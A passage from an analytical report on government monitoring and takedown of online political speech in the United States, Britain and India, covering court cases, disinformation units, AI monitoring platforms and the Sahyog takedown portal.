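The claim that the reports concerned voting procedures is only partly right. The Partnership excluded comments about candidates' character and actions, but only 21% of its tickets involved false information about how to vote, while 72% involved attempts to cast doubt on the results. (A ticket could belong to more than one category.) A post with the wrong election date can keep someone from voting, and almost nobody would defend it as political opinion, but a claim that officials miscounted the ballots is an accusation against people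 in office, even when it is false.

The analysts relied partly on election officials to determine what was true. One ticket concerned "Sharpiegate", the claim that poll workers had given voters felt-tip pens that would invalidate their ballots. Officials supplied information on the ticket, and they were well placed to know how their machines read ink. But if an election office had made a mistake, the same procedure would have let it help judge a complaint about itself. About 42% of tickets included a link to an outside fact-check, some of which came from official government accounts.

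As with Twitter's suspensions, the large number of tickets about Trump's supporters does not prove bias, because the two sides may have posted different things. The Partnership found that tickets about only left-leaning accounts were as likely to include a fact-check as tickets about only right-leaning ones. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison leaves out posts that never became tickets.

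### What the Supreme Court decided

A federal district court in Louisiana found that officials had probably coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms, and ordered the officials to stop. An appeals court largely agreed, although it found that CISA had encouraged the platforms without coercing them. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Standing requires showing a harm that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

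The plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so their past treatment counted only as evidence of what might happen next. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, said they had to show that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it.

Jim Hoft, who owns the Gateway Pundit website, was the only plaintiff who wanted to post about elections, and so the only one who might have had a case against CISA. He relied on a CISA spreadsheet of posts that various bodies had flagged. It showed that the Partnership, not CISA, had reported a Gateway Pundit article to Twitter, but not whether Twitter had acted on the report. By then CISA had stopped forwarding reports, which made future harm harder to prove.

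Of the plaintiffs, Jill Hines, a health activist, had the strongest case, but Facebook had begun restricting her pages in October 2020, before Biden took office. Justice Barrett noted that Facebook had announced tougher Covid-19 rules in early February 2021, before the White House began contacting the company. That is hard to reconcile with the House report, which attributed a policy change that same month to tense conversations with the new administration, and the Supreme Court did not resolve the conflict.

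Barrett also criticised the district court's account of the facts. The court had found that Twitter created a special channel to handle a flood of White House demands for censorship. According to the record, an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told him about a portal for reporting similar problems.

The majority accepted that the government had played a role in some moderation decisions. It expressed no view on the central question in the case, which was when official pressure turns a company's decision into the government's own. The ruling therefore neither cleared the officials nor found that they had broken the law.

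The standing requirement puts a heavy burden on someone like Ana. She would need to know when an official flagged her post, when the platform acted, and whether the flag caused the platform to act. The official and the platform hold that information, and neither has to tell her that the flag exists. In his dissent, Alito argued that Hines had shown enough to establish standing, and warned that future officials would learn that a sophisticated campaign of coercion "may get by".

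### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Four weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had unanimously explained the rule that it did not address in *Murthy*. Maria Vullo had regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had told executives at Lloyd's of London she would be less interested in unrelated violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The case was at an early stage, so the justices had to assume that the allegations were true.

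Under the ruling, officials may criticise a speaker as forcefully as they like and try to persuade companies to cut ties. They may not use the power of the state to punish or suppress the speech. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action. Lower courts generally consider four questions:

- What words and tone did the official use?
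- Does the official have regulatory power over the recipient?
- Did the recipient perceive a threat?
- Did the official refer to adverse consequences?

No single answer is decisive. A threat does not have to be explicit, and an offer to overlook a violation can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute it.

By this test, CISA's forwarded reports look much closer to persuasion than the White House messages do. CISA typically told platforms that they would face no consequences for refusing. But in March 2021, a White House adviser told Facebook that "internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it", and Facebook promised new measures against posts that discouraged vaccination. The White House messages are still harder to classify as coercion than the conduct in *Vullo*, because the staff who wrote them could not bring a case against Facebook themselves. Vullo, the official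 in that case, could open investigations and impose settlements with large fines.

The NRA won on the principle, but the appeals court later ruled for Vullo on qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

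### How the Missouri case ended

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). In it he accused the previous administration of having "trampled free speech rights" over the last four years, and told the attorney general to investigate that period and recommend remedies. That period began in January 2021, so the inquiry leaves out autumn 2020, when CISA and the Partnership were reporting election posts during Trump's first term.

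The order also changed the lawsuit, because the government now agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the original plaintiffs had joined the government, Jayanta Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Martin Kulldorff in a post at the health department. On 23 March 2026, the two sides signed a settlement, the *Consent Decree* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. The settlement runs for ten years from the court's approval, and the Louisiana Attorney General's Office describes it as the end of the litigation.

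The decree forbids the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA to threaten social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. These agencies also may not direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions. The limits are considerable:

- It does not bind the White House or the FBI.
- It protects only the plaintiffs' posts, on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. For Missouri and Louisiana, this means posts by state agencies and officials acting in their official roles, not those of ordinary residents.
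- Agencies may still give platforms information to use as they wish, and may say publicly that a post is wrong.
- If an agency breaks the terms, the court can only order it to withdraw the offending statement and declare that statement void.

The settlement also states that it is not an admission about the facts, except where it explicitly says otherwise. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, nevertheless announced it with the line "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech" (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026). A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that the Biden administration's pressure campaign was among its "most egregious acts of corruption". By then nobody in the case had a reason to defend the earlier officials,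 so no court tested that description at trial.

### What the United States gave up

When CISA stopped forwarding posts to platforms, a government office lost a way to reach the people who moderate political speech. Even with a disclaimer, an agency could have used these reports to draw a company's attention to a president's critics, and the critics would probably not have known. Ending the practice protects the opponents of whichever party holds the White House.

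Some of the reports that election officials sent to platforms through the Center for Internet Security were about plain fraud, including a fake Kentucky election website and an email that sent Arizona voters to a bogus page asking for their Social Security numbers. A shared channel helps small county offices, which may not know whom to contact at each platform. Limiting the channel to impersonation, phishing and wrong voting instructions would have kept most of this benefit while excluding accusations against officials.

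The Partnership also named the sitting president as a leading source of false election claims, which CISA could hardly have done. Researchers outside government can check an official campaign in this way, and they can publish figures that let critics check their work. But the Partnership weakened its claim to independence by accepting tickets from the State Department and one of the two main parties. It would have been a more convincing watchdog if it had published its findings without also passing officials' reports to platforms.

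Its independence was also vulnerable because some of its University of Washington researchers received support from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. A government that dislikes such researchers' findings can pressure them through their grants without contacting a platform. The consent decree would not prevent that, or stop an agency from reading people's posts and acting directly against whoever wrote them, as immigration authorities later did.

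## Britain: the counter-disinformation unit and its AI platform

Britain put its monitoring team inside a government department, where ministers chose the subjects it watched. The team began in March 2019 as a temporary group from several departments, became the permanent Counter Disinformation Unit during the pandemic, and was renamed the National Security Online Information Team in October 2023.

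The unit's purpose included elections from the start. Susannah Storey (2025), the senior civil servant who oversaw the unit during the pandemic, told Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 that officials tested the plan for it on an imaginary general election. They then ran the unit during the December 2019 general election. Ministers assigned it to Covid-19 in March 2020, and it later shifted to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At the busiest point of the pandemic, about 25 people from the lead department worked in the unit.

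### How a post reached a platform

Ministers limited the unit to content that put public health, public safety or national security at risk. Storey said that harm to the government's political agenda fell outside this remit.

Staff and contractors searched public posts by keyword. The main contractor from January 2021 to August 2023 was Logically, a company that used AI to track false narratives. Its contracts were worth about £1.9 million. According to the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, Logically's promotional material described software that collected all public posts on the major social media platforms and flagged potential problems.

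Civil servants made the decisions that followed. An analyst judged whether a post was false or misleading, whether it could cause harm, and whether it seemed to break the platform's rules. A more experienced colleague reviewed every recommendation to flag a post, and complex cases went to a senior official. The unit, a trusted flagger on the big platforms, then sent the platform a link to the post.

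The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) has published extracts from the unit's compliance policy. The policy bars staff from using people's names as search terms or building up a picture of a private individual. It also bars them from flagging posts by journalists, political parties or elected officials. That last rule protects an opposition leader, but probably not a volunteer like Ana who posts from her own account.

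Storey described the policy as a write-up of existing practice, but officials began compiling it only in autumn 2021 and sent staff the final version in April 2023. It is therefore better evidence of what the department expected by then than of what analysts did in 2020.

### What the unit flagged

In June 2023 the government gave examples of what the unit had reported, including claims that bleach cures Covid-19 (UK government's *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*). Storey described another from March 2022, when the Russian Embassy tweeted that the injured pregnant women in pictures from a bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol were actors. The unit reported the tweet and Twitter removed it. The government also said that more than 95% of the unit's reports since the invasion of Ukraine concerned state-backed disinformation. That figure leaves out most of the pandemic, the period the unit's critics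 complain about.

Platforms often disagreed with the unit. Twitter judged that only 42% of the unit's reports concerned posts that broke Twitter's rules, according to *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The group takes this as a sign that the unit either ignored its own test or applied it badly. The figure is also evidence that Twitter felt free to reject the unit's reports, as platforms often did with reports from American officials.

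Either way, it is hard to judge the scale, because the total number of reports is still secret. MPs had asked for it 19 times by June 2023, and ministers refused each time. In *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024), Big Brother Watch announced that flags had fallen by 95% since it began publishing its findings, but it didn't give a total either.

### Who was in the files

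Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023) drew on scores of freedom of information requests and on subject access requests that dozens of public figures made for it. Under British law, a subject access request lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. The files came from the Counter Disinformation Unit, its contractors and the Rapid Response Unit, a separate Cabinet Office team that tracked media coverage until the government closed it in August 2022.

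Being in a file is different from having a post flagged to a platform. This table sets some of the cases that Big Brother Watch reported beside Storey's example of the Russian tweet:

| Whose words | Who recorded them | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex de Figueiredo, an academic who questioned vaccinating all children against Covid-19 | Counter Disinformation Unit or a contractor | None |
| A Big Brother Watch campaigner who shared a petition on Parliament's website | Counter Disinformation Unit or a contractor | None |
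| A radio guest who told the presenter Julia Hartley-Brewer how lockdown had hurt her | Counter Disinformation Unit or a contractor | None |
| The *Daily Mail*, which questioned the government's epidemic modelling | Rapid Response Unit | The health department publicly called the article misleading |
| A courier who posted that he would deliver Covid-19 tests the next morning | Rapid Response Unit | Officials asked Facebook to delete the post |
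| The Russian Embassy | Counter Disinformation Unit | Twitter removed the tweet |

Only the courier's post and the embassy's tweet led to a request to a platform, and neither criticised British policy. Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (2024) described the unit as flagging politicians' posts for removal, but Big Brother Watch reported from the files that officials recorded politicians' words. The confusion is understandable, because officials also used "flag" to mean drawing a colleague's attention to something.

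A record can still do damage without a platform's involvement. The Rapid Response Unit sent the *Daily Mail* article to the health department with the warning that "these damaging claims could affect compliance" with Covid-19 restrictions. The department then attacked the article on Twitter and deleted its tweet after a row about censorship. The newspaper could reply in print the next day, but an academic or a campaigner with a small following could not.

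Logically's explanation for including lawful posts is more worrying than any single entry. The Free Speech Union reported that, according to a spokesman, the company sometimes reported legitimate-looking posts if they could be "weaponised". People who spread false claims like to quote real experts, so almost any effective criticism of a vaccine policy would meet that test.

### The government's reply

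The government's main answer is that the unit followed narratives and never monitored individuals. The files are compatible with this, because an analyst who searches for "vaccine passports" will find their best-known opponents without typing anyone's name. The distinction matters less to the people recorded than it does legally.

The government's account of the Rapid Response Unit is harder to defend. In the fact sheet, it compared the unit to a press cuttings service and said the unit had never had any contact with social media companies. Big Brother Watch obtained an email of 10 April 2020 in which a member of the unit asked Facebook to delete the courier's post "urgently", and counted at least six such requests that month. *How we are fighting the spread of false coronavirus information online*, by Subhajit Banerjee, a member of the unit, had also listed "working with platforms to remove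 harmful content" among the unit's methods.

Ministers were just as reluctant to discuss the Counter Disinformation Unit's size. By June 2023 its department had refused in full 19 of the 20 or more freedom of information requests from Big Brother Watch, saying that even the unit's budget was too sensitive to reveal. Storey later gave the unit's staff numbers and the value of each contract to the Covid inquiry, so it is hard to see why Parliament could not have had them earlier.

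### What the reviews found

In April 2024 a House of Commons committee said it was concerned about the unit's "lack of transparency and accountability" and "the appropriateness of its reach". In its report, *Trusted voices*, it asked the government to commission an independent review within a year. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also made an initial assessment of the unit, then closed the matter without opening a full investigation (ICO, 2024).

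The Covid inquiry gave the most favourable verdict on the unit, in Baroness Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026). According to Starkey's *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'* (2026), the inquiry concluded that the unit had acted in a "lawful, necessary and proportionate" way. The inquiry also saw nothing wrong in principle with monitoring public posts about vaccines.

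Molly Kingsley, who co-founded a campaign to keep schools open, called this "manifestly incorrect". The files on her include a tweet from December 2020 that described school closures as "unforgivable". Her objection has some force. This part of the inquiry dealt with vaccines and treatments, and a finding that officials could properly watch for false claims about vaccines does not explain why they needed a record of an opinion about schools.

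No court has settled the question either. Lawyers told Big Brother Watch that a challenge had almost no chance without a person known to have been censored, much the same obstacle that defeated the American plaintiffs. The unit's privacy rules make such a person harder to find. Analysts must leave usernames and the wording of posts out of the log of flagged content, and the unit normally deletes links within two years. These rules are a sensible protection of Ana's privacy, but they also make her less likely to learn from a subject access request what happened to her post.

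### Critics or opponents

The files are good evidence that officials and contractors recorded lawful criticism of the government, but much weaker evidence of harm to an opposition party. The people in them include Labour politicians such as Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, who had complained about a lack of support for businesses. But Big Brother Watch reports that they also include journalists, academics and David Davis, a senior MP in the governing Conservative Party who opposed vaccine passports. Most of them disagreed with pandemic policy. Nothing in the files shows that a party lost a post, a candidate or votes.

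Monitoring during the riots of summer 2024 came closer to serving the party in power. Labour had just taken office when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the renamed counter-disinformation unit to monitor social media. LBC reported that emails later released by a US congressional committee show officials complaining to TikTok and other companies about videos with "concerning narratives". The subjects included two that Labour's opponents campaign on: asylum seekers and "two-tier policing", the claim that police treat some groups more harshly than others.

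There was a real emergency, however, and officials told the companies that the videos were worsening tensions on the streets. Even Davis, who had wanted the unit shut down, said he had no real objection to its monitoring social media during the riots, according to the Free Speech Union. The reported extracts from the emails do not show that the posts came from an opposition party's campaigners or that the companies removed them, so they are not evidence of harm to such a party.

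### The Data Platform

While contractors were supplying reports, the government was also paying for its own software, the Counter Disinformation Data Platform. It collects public social media posts and helps analysts find false narratives, see what is spreading them, and detect attempts to manipulate online discussion. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) acknowledges in its privacy notice, *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023), that the posts may include people's political opinions. It says that it does not profile people or let the software make decisions about them, and that it usually deletes personal data within three months.

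The department awarded Faculty AI, a British company, a £2.3 million contract for the work. The fullest account of the project is a *Telegraph* article by Sarah Knapton, reproduced at length in *Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media* (Attenborough, 2025). The software is meant to analyse narratives, search for foreign interference and detect deepfakes. Analysts would use it to "find the most concerning posts" and tell policy and operations staff what might need action. Officials would then decide whether to refer a post to a social media company.

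Knapton's article also quotes the project's executive summary, from heavily redacted documents that Big Brother Watch obtained. The summary describes the platform as focused on national security for now, but adds that the tool "has the ability to be pivoted to focus on any priority area".

That sentence does not prove a plan to watch critics. Monitoring software is dual use by nature, and a department would be foolish to buy a new system for every crisis. The unit had already moved from elections to a pandemic to a war. The privacy notice was also broad from the beginning and referred to "areas of public interest" and to teams across government.

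The sentence is a problem because it makes a change of purpose a normal function of the system, and ministers can approve that change. Under the team's policy, they must agree to any sustained monitoring of a new subject. This stops an overeager analyst from collecting posts about, say, a housing shortage, but it would not stop a housing minister's colleagues from asking for them. France limits its own unit to foreign interference.

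Outsiders cannot easily check what the software can do. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request listed 13 documents about the platform, but the department withheld two in full, including the one on how the product operates. It argued that hostile states could use the details to avoid detection. That is a fair reason to hide a detection method but a poor one to hide the list of subjects ministers have approved, which the department could publish with dates without revealing anything about the code.

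The platform was being tested by February 2025, when Knapton reported that the tests focused on foreign states' influence during elections. In March the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that officials "use the platform" to analyse narratives about national security and public safety, and that it "is not used to restrict freedom of expression". On 27 January 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Faculty was still providing software development for it. Officials are therefore very likely using the platform in 2026, though Narayan did not say how widely or on which subjects. The government also receives analysis of online narratives from another company, the Global Strategy Network.

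### Files on critics of Prevent

A government needs little technology to keep track of its critics, as a smaller case shows. Prevent is Britain's programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism, and its opponents have long accused it of stigmatising Muslims. Between March 2024 and February 2025, the Prevent Standards and Compliance Unit, which is linked to the Home Office, collected 77 "observations" about critics of the programme, mostly from X.

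The documents became public on 25 September 2026 through a press release from the campaign group Rights & Security International, *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026). Many of the posts the unit collected were by individuals. Others were by or about organisations, including the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. The unit also collected articles from the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph*.

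Smith could not establish whether the unit used any automated tool. It may not have needed one, since 77 items in a year is about three a fortnight, and one person could find that many by searching manually.

The unit files the posts as "open-source complaints" and tries to verify the allegations in them. An innocent explanation is that a body responsible for standards wants to hear about failures even when nobody writes to it directly. But a person who criticises Prevent on X has not chosen to complain to the government, and may not know that their post has been filed as a complaint. It is also unclear what else the unit does with the posts, or who else can see them.

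The collection began under a Conservative government and continued under Labour, which suggests that officials were tracking criticism of a policy regardless of which party was running it. Smith reported no case in which a critic was punished or a post removed. The Home Office at first refused to release the documents, and released them only after Rights & Security International won an appeal to the Information Commissioner's Office.

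## India: takedown orders through the Sahyog portal

In 2023 India's government changed its internet rules to provide for a Fact Check Unit to judge claims about government business. Liberation's *Free Speech is Withheld in India*, an article hostile to the governing BJP, described the proposed unit as able to dictate which "facts" could stay online. Such a unit would at least have to say that a claim is untrue, and critics could answer with evidence. Officials now send takedown orders to platforms through Sahyog, a web portal that requires no such finding. An official states that a post is unlawful, and the platform has three hours to remove it.

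### What a notice threatens

The Ministry of Home Affairs launched Sahyog in 2024, after the Delhi High Court noted a need to reduce platforms' delays in acting on takedown requests. The portal connects central ministries, state ministries and local police forces with platforms and internet providers, according to an analysis by the digital rights group SFLC.in (Software Freedom Law Center, India). A nodal officer at each authority decides which posts are unlawful and sends the notices. Sahyog only transmits these notices and does not find or assess posts.

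The notices get their force from section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which gives platforms "safe harbour", meaning they are not liable for what their users post. Under section 79(3)(b), a platform can lose that protection if it leaves a post up after the government has told it the post is unlawful, and prosecutors could then pursue the company over it. A Meta employee quoted in The News Minute's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* said of the notices that "we have to comply".

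A Sahyog notice is a takedown order rather than a flag, because refusal carries a legal penalty. The government, however, told the Karnataka High Court that it can issue binding blocking directions only under a different provision, section 69A. On that view, a platform is free to ignore a Sahyog notice and risk a court case, but a company with hundreds of millions of Indian users is unlikely to do so over one person's post.

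On 20 February 2026, India cut the time platforms have to comply with takedown orders from 36 hours to three. The European Union allows only one hour for terrorist content, but its law is limited to that narrow category and requires the authority to give reasons. A company can check that a notice is genuine within three hours, but a lawyer can seldom decide in that time whether a joke about a minister is defamatory.

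It is also unclear how closely senior officials supervise the notices. The freelance journalist Sachin Gupta told The News Minute that X had sent him two notices, both from police inspectors in Uttar Pradesh. One concerned a video of a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary. Gupta said senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about either notice when he called them.

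### The safeguards of section 69A

The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) because of the procedure attached to it. The differences are large:

| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b), through Sahyog |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The government must record them in writing | The notice cites a law and a link |
| The person who posted | The rules provide for notice to them | The procedure does not provide for notice to them |
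| Review | A committee reviews the order | No equivalent committee |

The left-hand column describes the law more accurately than the practice. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) reports that in early 2026, X users whose posts the government had blocked under section 69A received an automated message saying that X was "unable to provide additional information due to legal restrictions". Moving every order back to section 69A would restore a written record and a review inside the government, both of which a court could use later, but someone like Ana, the opposition volunteer, might still not be told why her post had disappeared.

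### Which steps use software

People appear to do much of the searching. In July 2026 SFLC.in objected to a drive in which the Delhi Police's social media monitoring team scanned platforms for "objectionable" posts and then sent notices to the companies. The Delhi Police report to the national home ministry, so the central government's own force is doing the monitoring. The known facts do not show that AI picked the posts, though the team may well use software to scan for them.

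Platforms' use of automation after they receive a notice is much better documented. To meet the three-hour deadline, Meta has reportedly connected its systems to Sahyog so that they process orders without employee review, Iyer (2026) writes in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*. According to Mathrubhumi's *India's takedown nation*, YouTube takes down less than Facebook and Instagram because its staff still review requests before complying.

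The February rules also require platforms to block identical copies of content already covered by an order. Software can do this by reducing each file or text to a short fingerprint and searching for the same fingerprint elsewhere. It rarely makes mistakes about whether two files match, and it doesn't need to understand the post. But it ignores why someone posted the copy, so it treats a journalist who reposts a hateful video to expose it the same as the person who made it.

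Thirty other volunteers posted the same text as Ana. If an Indian officer declared her message unlawful on Thursday evening, a matching system could remove all thirty-one posts that night, even though the officer had looked at only one. The officer would not need to find a network or claim that the accounts were fake.

Some removals are unrelated to Sahyog. In August 2026 Meta took down a reel of student protesters in clothes they said had been torn when the police beat them. ThePrint's *Protesters' torn clothes flagged as 'sexual content'* (2026) reports that the platform had classed such footage as sexual. The removal looks like a false positive in Meta's own moderation, and the government was probably not responsible.

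### The Karnataka judgment

X challenged Sahyog in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that section 79(3)(b) describes when a platform loses its immunity and gives officials no power to order anything removed. Such orders, it said, could come only from a court or through section 69A. On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the petition in a judgment of 351 pages. According to SFLC.in's analysis, he had four main reasons:

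- Only Indian citizens can claim the constitutional right to free speech, and X is an American company.
- *Shreya Singhal* dealt with an older set of rules, made when the internet was smaller, so it does not control the rules of 2021.
- Officials do not act on a whim, because each notice identifies the link and the law that the post allegedly breaks.
- By the time officials had completed the "rigamarole of procedure" under section 69A, an unlawful post would already have done its damage.

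The argument about speed is the strongest of these. A fake investment scheme or an intimate video can ruin someone in a day, and the judge noted that X had reported 31 pending complaints about child sexual exploitation in a month without acting on any of them. The need for speed justifies a fast first step, but it doesn't justify omitting written reasons or a review of the order a week later.

SFLC.in points out that sections 69A and 79 have not changed since 2015. It also argues that the judge overlooked DigiPub, an association of 92 digital news publishers that had joined the case on X's side. Its members are Indian and do have the right to free speech. SFLC.in agrees that companies should answer for their algorithms and that social media harms women and young people, but thinks the judgment used "a machete to solve a problem that requires a scalpel". The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown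 of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses the court of "paying lip service" to the constitutional limits on censorship.

The critics' best evidence comes from the government's description of the system. Its lawyers told the court that the orders cover only unlawful information, and they gave information "showing the Nation in a poor state" as one example. An opposition party shows the nation in a poor state whenever it campaigns on unemployment or hospital waiting lists.

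The outcome partly resembles *Murthy v. Missouri*, where American users failed because they could not show that an official's message led to the removal of their posts. In India, the company that received the notices could not rely on the right to free speech, and the citizens who hold that right often never see the notices.

### Appeals on hold

X and DigiPub both appealed to a larger bench of the same court. Two more challenges, one by the comedian Kunal Kamra, were pending in the Bombay High Court. The central government asked the Supreme Court to take over all four cases. On 22 July 2026, the Supreme Court stayed them while it considered the request, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Supreme Court asked for responses by 10 August.

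The stay halted the four lawsuits but not the portal, so for now officials can keep sending notices while nobody can get a ruling on the challenges. A good reason to combine the cases is that one Supreme Court judgment would settle the law for the whole country.

Other courts are also dealing with Sahyog. On 14 August X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that it join the portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October the Supreme Court, discussing child sexual abuse material, said that its expectations of Sahyog were "much more than what it is, as of now, capable of doing". The idea, as summarised in the headline of Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026), is that the portal could find and remove such material itself. Searching for abuse images is one of the most defensible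 uses of automatic detection, but it would turn Sahyog from a channel for orders into a monitoring system. Officials who already use the portal to report political posts would then have a search function available.

### What the 5.44 million figure counts

Meta's published figures for India show a sudden break in 2026:

| Period | Items Meta restricted in India |
|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | 1,090 |
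| January to June 2023 | 9,470 |
| July to December 2023 | 4,460 |
| January to June 2025 | about 28,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 41,400 |
| January to June 2026 | 5.44 million |

The latest figure is 194 times the one for a year earlier, but the number of orders did not necessarily rise that much. Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* explains that the company counts pieces of content, so one order can produce thousands of entries. The count excludes anything Meta removed for breaking its own rules. It includes content that Meta must restrict automatically, "at scale", in a few countries. India was one of them by April 2026.

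Fathima Zahra H (2026), in *Meta's content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*, reports that Meta attributed most of the increase to automated compliance and not to a matching rise in individual orders. (54.4 lakh is 5.44 million.) Figures from other countries support this. Indonesia, where Meta also restricts content automatically, had 20.6 million restricted items in the same six months, while South Korea, in third place, had about 410,000.

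The government's figures support the same conclusion. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) reports that the government flagged 298,000 links on social media between March and July 2026. Even if all those links had led to Facebook or Instagram, they would equal only about 5% of Meta's total. The comparison is rough because the periods differ by some months, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Software must have supplied most of the rest, by matching copies or by detecting content that it classed as unlawful.

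Orders have nevertheless risen steeply. Iyer cites nearly 200,000 between March and July 2026, compared with about 2,300 in the year ending in October 2025. Reports differ on who sent them. Business Today attributes over 82% of the 298,000 links to state governments, which would leave at most 54,000 for the central government. Mathrubhumi, citing the *Indian Express*, attributes about 195,000 directions in the same months to the central government. The 195,000 may include state orders that passed through the central government's portal.

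X received 29,118 requests in January to June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91%. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) notes that X does not publish the kind of regular statistics that Meta does, so these figures need some care. Still, 91% is far above the 35% of links on which platforms visibly acted for the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020, or the 42% of British reports that Twitter upheld. Both the content and the consequences of refusing a request were different in each case.

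### Opposition parties and a movement of cockroaches

In the clearest case of an order against an opposition party, Meta restricted two AI-generated videos in India after notices from the Delhi Police, a force under the national government. The videos came from Congress, the BJP's main national rival, and showed Prime Minister Modi with Gautam Adani, the chairman of a large business group. Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India* reports that Meta found no breach of its own rules and acted because it could have lost safe harbour by refusing. A realistic fake of a prime minister can mislead voters, and a court might have upheld the notices on that ground, but the police did not have to persuade a court before the videos were blocked.

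The Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which is in opposition nationally, lost the entire Facebook and Instagram pages of its branch in Gujarat, Modi's home state. On 17 August 2026 the Supreme Court directed Meta to restore them on condition that objectionable posts were removed (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages*).

The order restored the party's page on the condition that the disputed posts be removed. Blocking the whole page had gone further than removing those posts would have, because it also stopped the party from posting anything new there and cut it off from its followers. The order also shows that a party with lawyers can get a remedy from the highest court. The restoration does not prove that the BJP engineered the block, since a page can disappear because of a police notice, a court order or a platform's own decision.

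Earlier that month, AAP and the Congress youth wing had complained that Meta kept removing their Instagram posts (Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party*). The complaints came less than two weeks after a wave of protests led by the Cockroach Janta Party ended. The Cockroach Janta Party is a satirical movement that began as an Instagram page after India's Chief Justice called unemployed young people "cockroaches". According to Iyer, it has 24.8 million followers, more than any political party in India.

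The movement demanded the resignation of the education minister over a leaked exam paper. After a protest on 20 July, its Instagram account became temporarily unavailable in India because of what Meta called a "legal request". The movement's founder blamed Modi. The restriction, whoever requested it, did not prevent the minister's resignation on 25 July.

On 10 October the movement and opposition parties returned to Delhi to demand the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner over changes to the electoral roll. That day, the IT ministry sent Meta an advisory about its recommendation algorithms, asking the company to avoid "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives". The advisory came as a protest against the government's handling of elections was reaching millions of users, though a ministry could give that advice in good faith, because recommendation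 systems do tend to show people more of what they have watched. On 11 October, Instagram restricted access in India to a video of a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her, which had been viewed more than 11 million times.

### Two satirical accounts

Satire is a hard case for a takedown system because it is often rude, exaggerated and literally false. The Observer Post reports that Meta has restricted access in India to the Facebook pages of the satirist Rajeev Nigam and the news outlets Molitics and National Dastak. Visitors see a message saying that Meta has complied with a legal request.

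The Quint spoke to people whose pages Meta had blocked in this way. One said that the notification cited section 79(3)(b) but did not identify the post at fault. A satirist who doesn't know which post it was cannot delete it or easily argue that it was lawful. The Gujarat branch of AAP could at least negotiate over particular posts.

Meta usually tells users which authority asked for a restriction, but it lists India among seven places where it does not, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. X sometimes reveals more. *Blocked, never told why*, a December 2026 article by Surya and Usmani, describes a post in which the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy satirized the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), a Tamil Nadu party, for contradicting itself over a bill on redrawing constituencies. Within hours, X told him that it had restricted the post at the request of the central IT ministry. Rangaswamy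 said, "I have not violated any community standards."

The joke in his case was about the DMK, not the BJP, which complicates the idea that the ministry simply protects its own party. SFLC.in counted 24 blocking orders connected with the same bill, which suggests officials were responding to the subject rather than to who was being mocked. Blocking by subject would still shape debate on a question that affects how many seats each region gets in Parliament.

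### Fraud and abuse, or politics

The government says that most takedowns in the last two years have targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material, and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the content taken down after the youth protests was political. Both could be true because they cover different periods.

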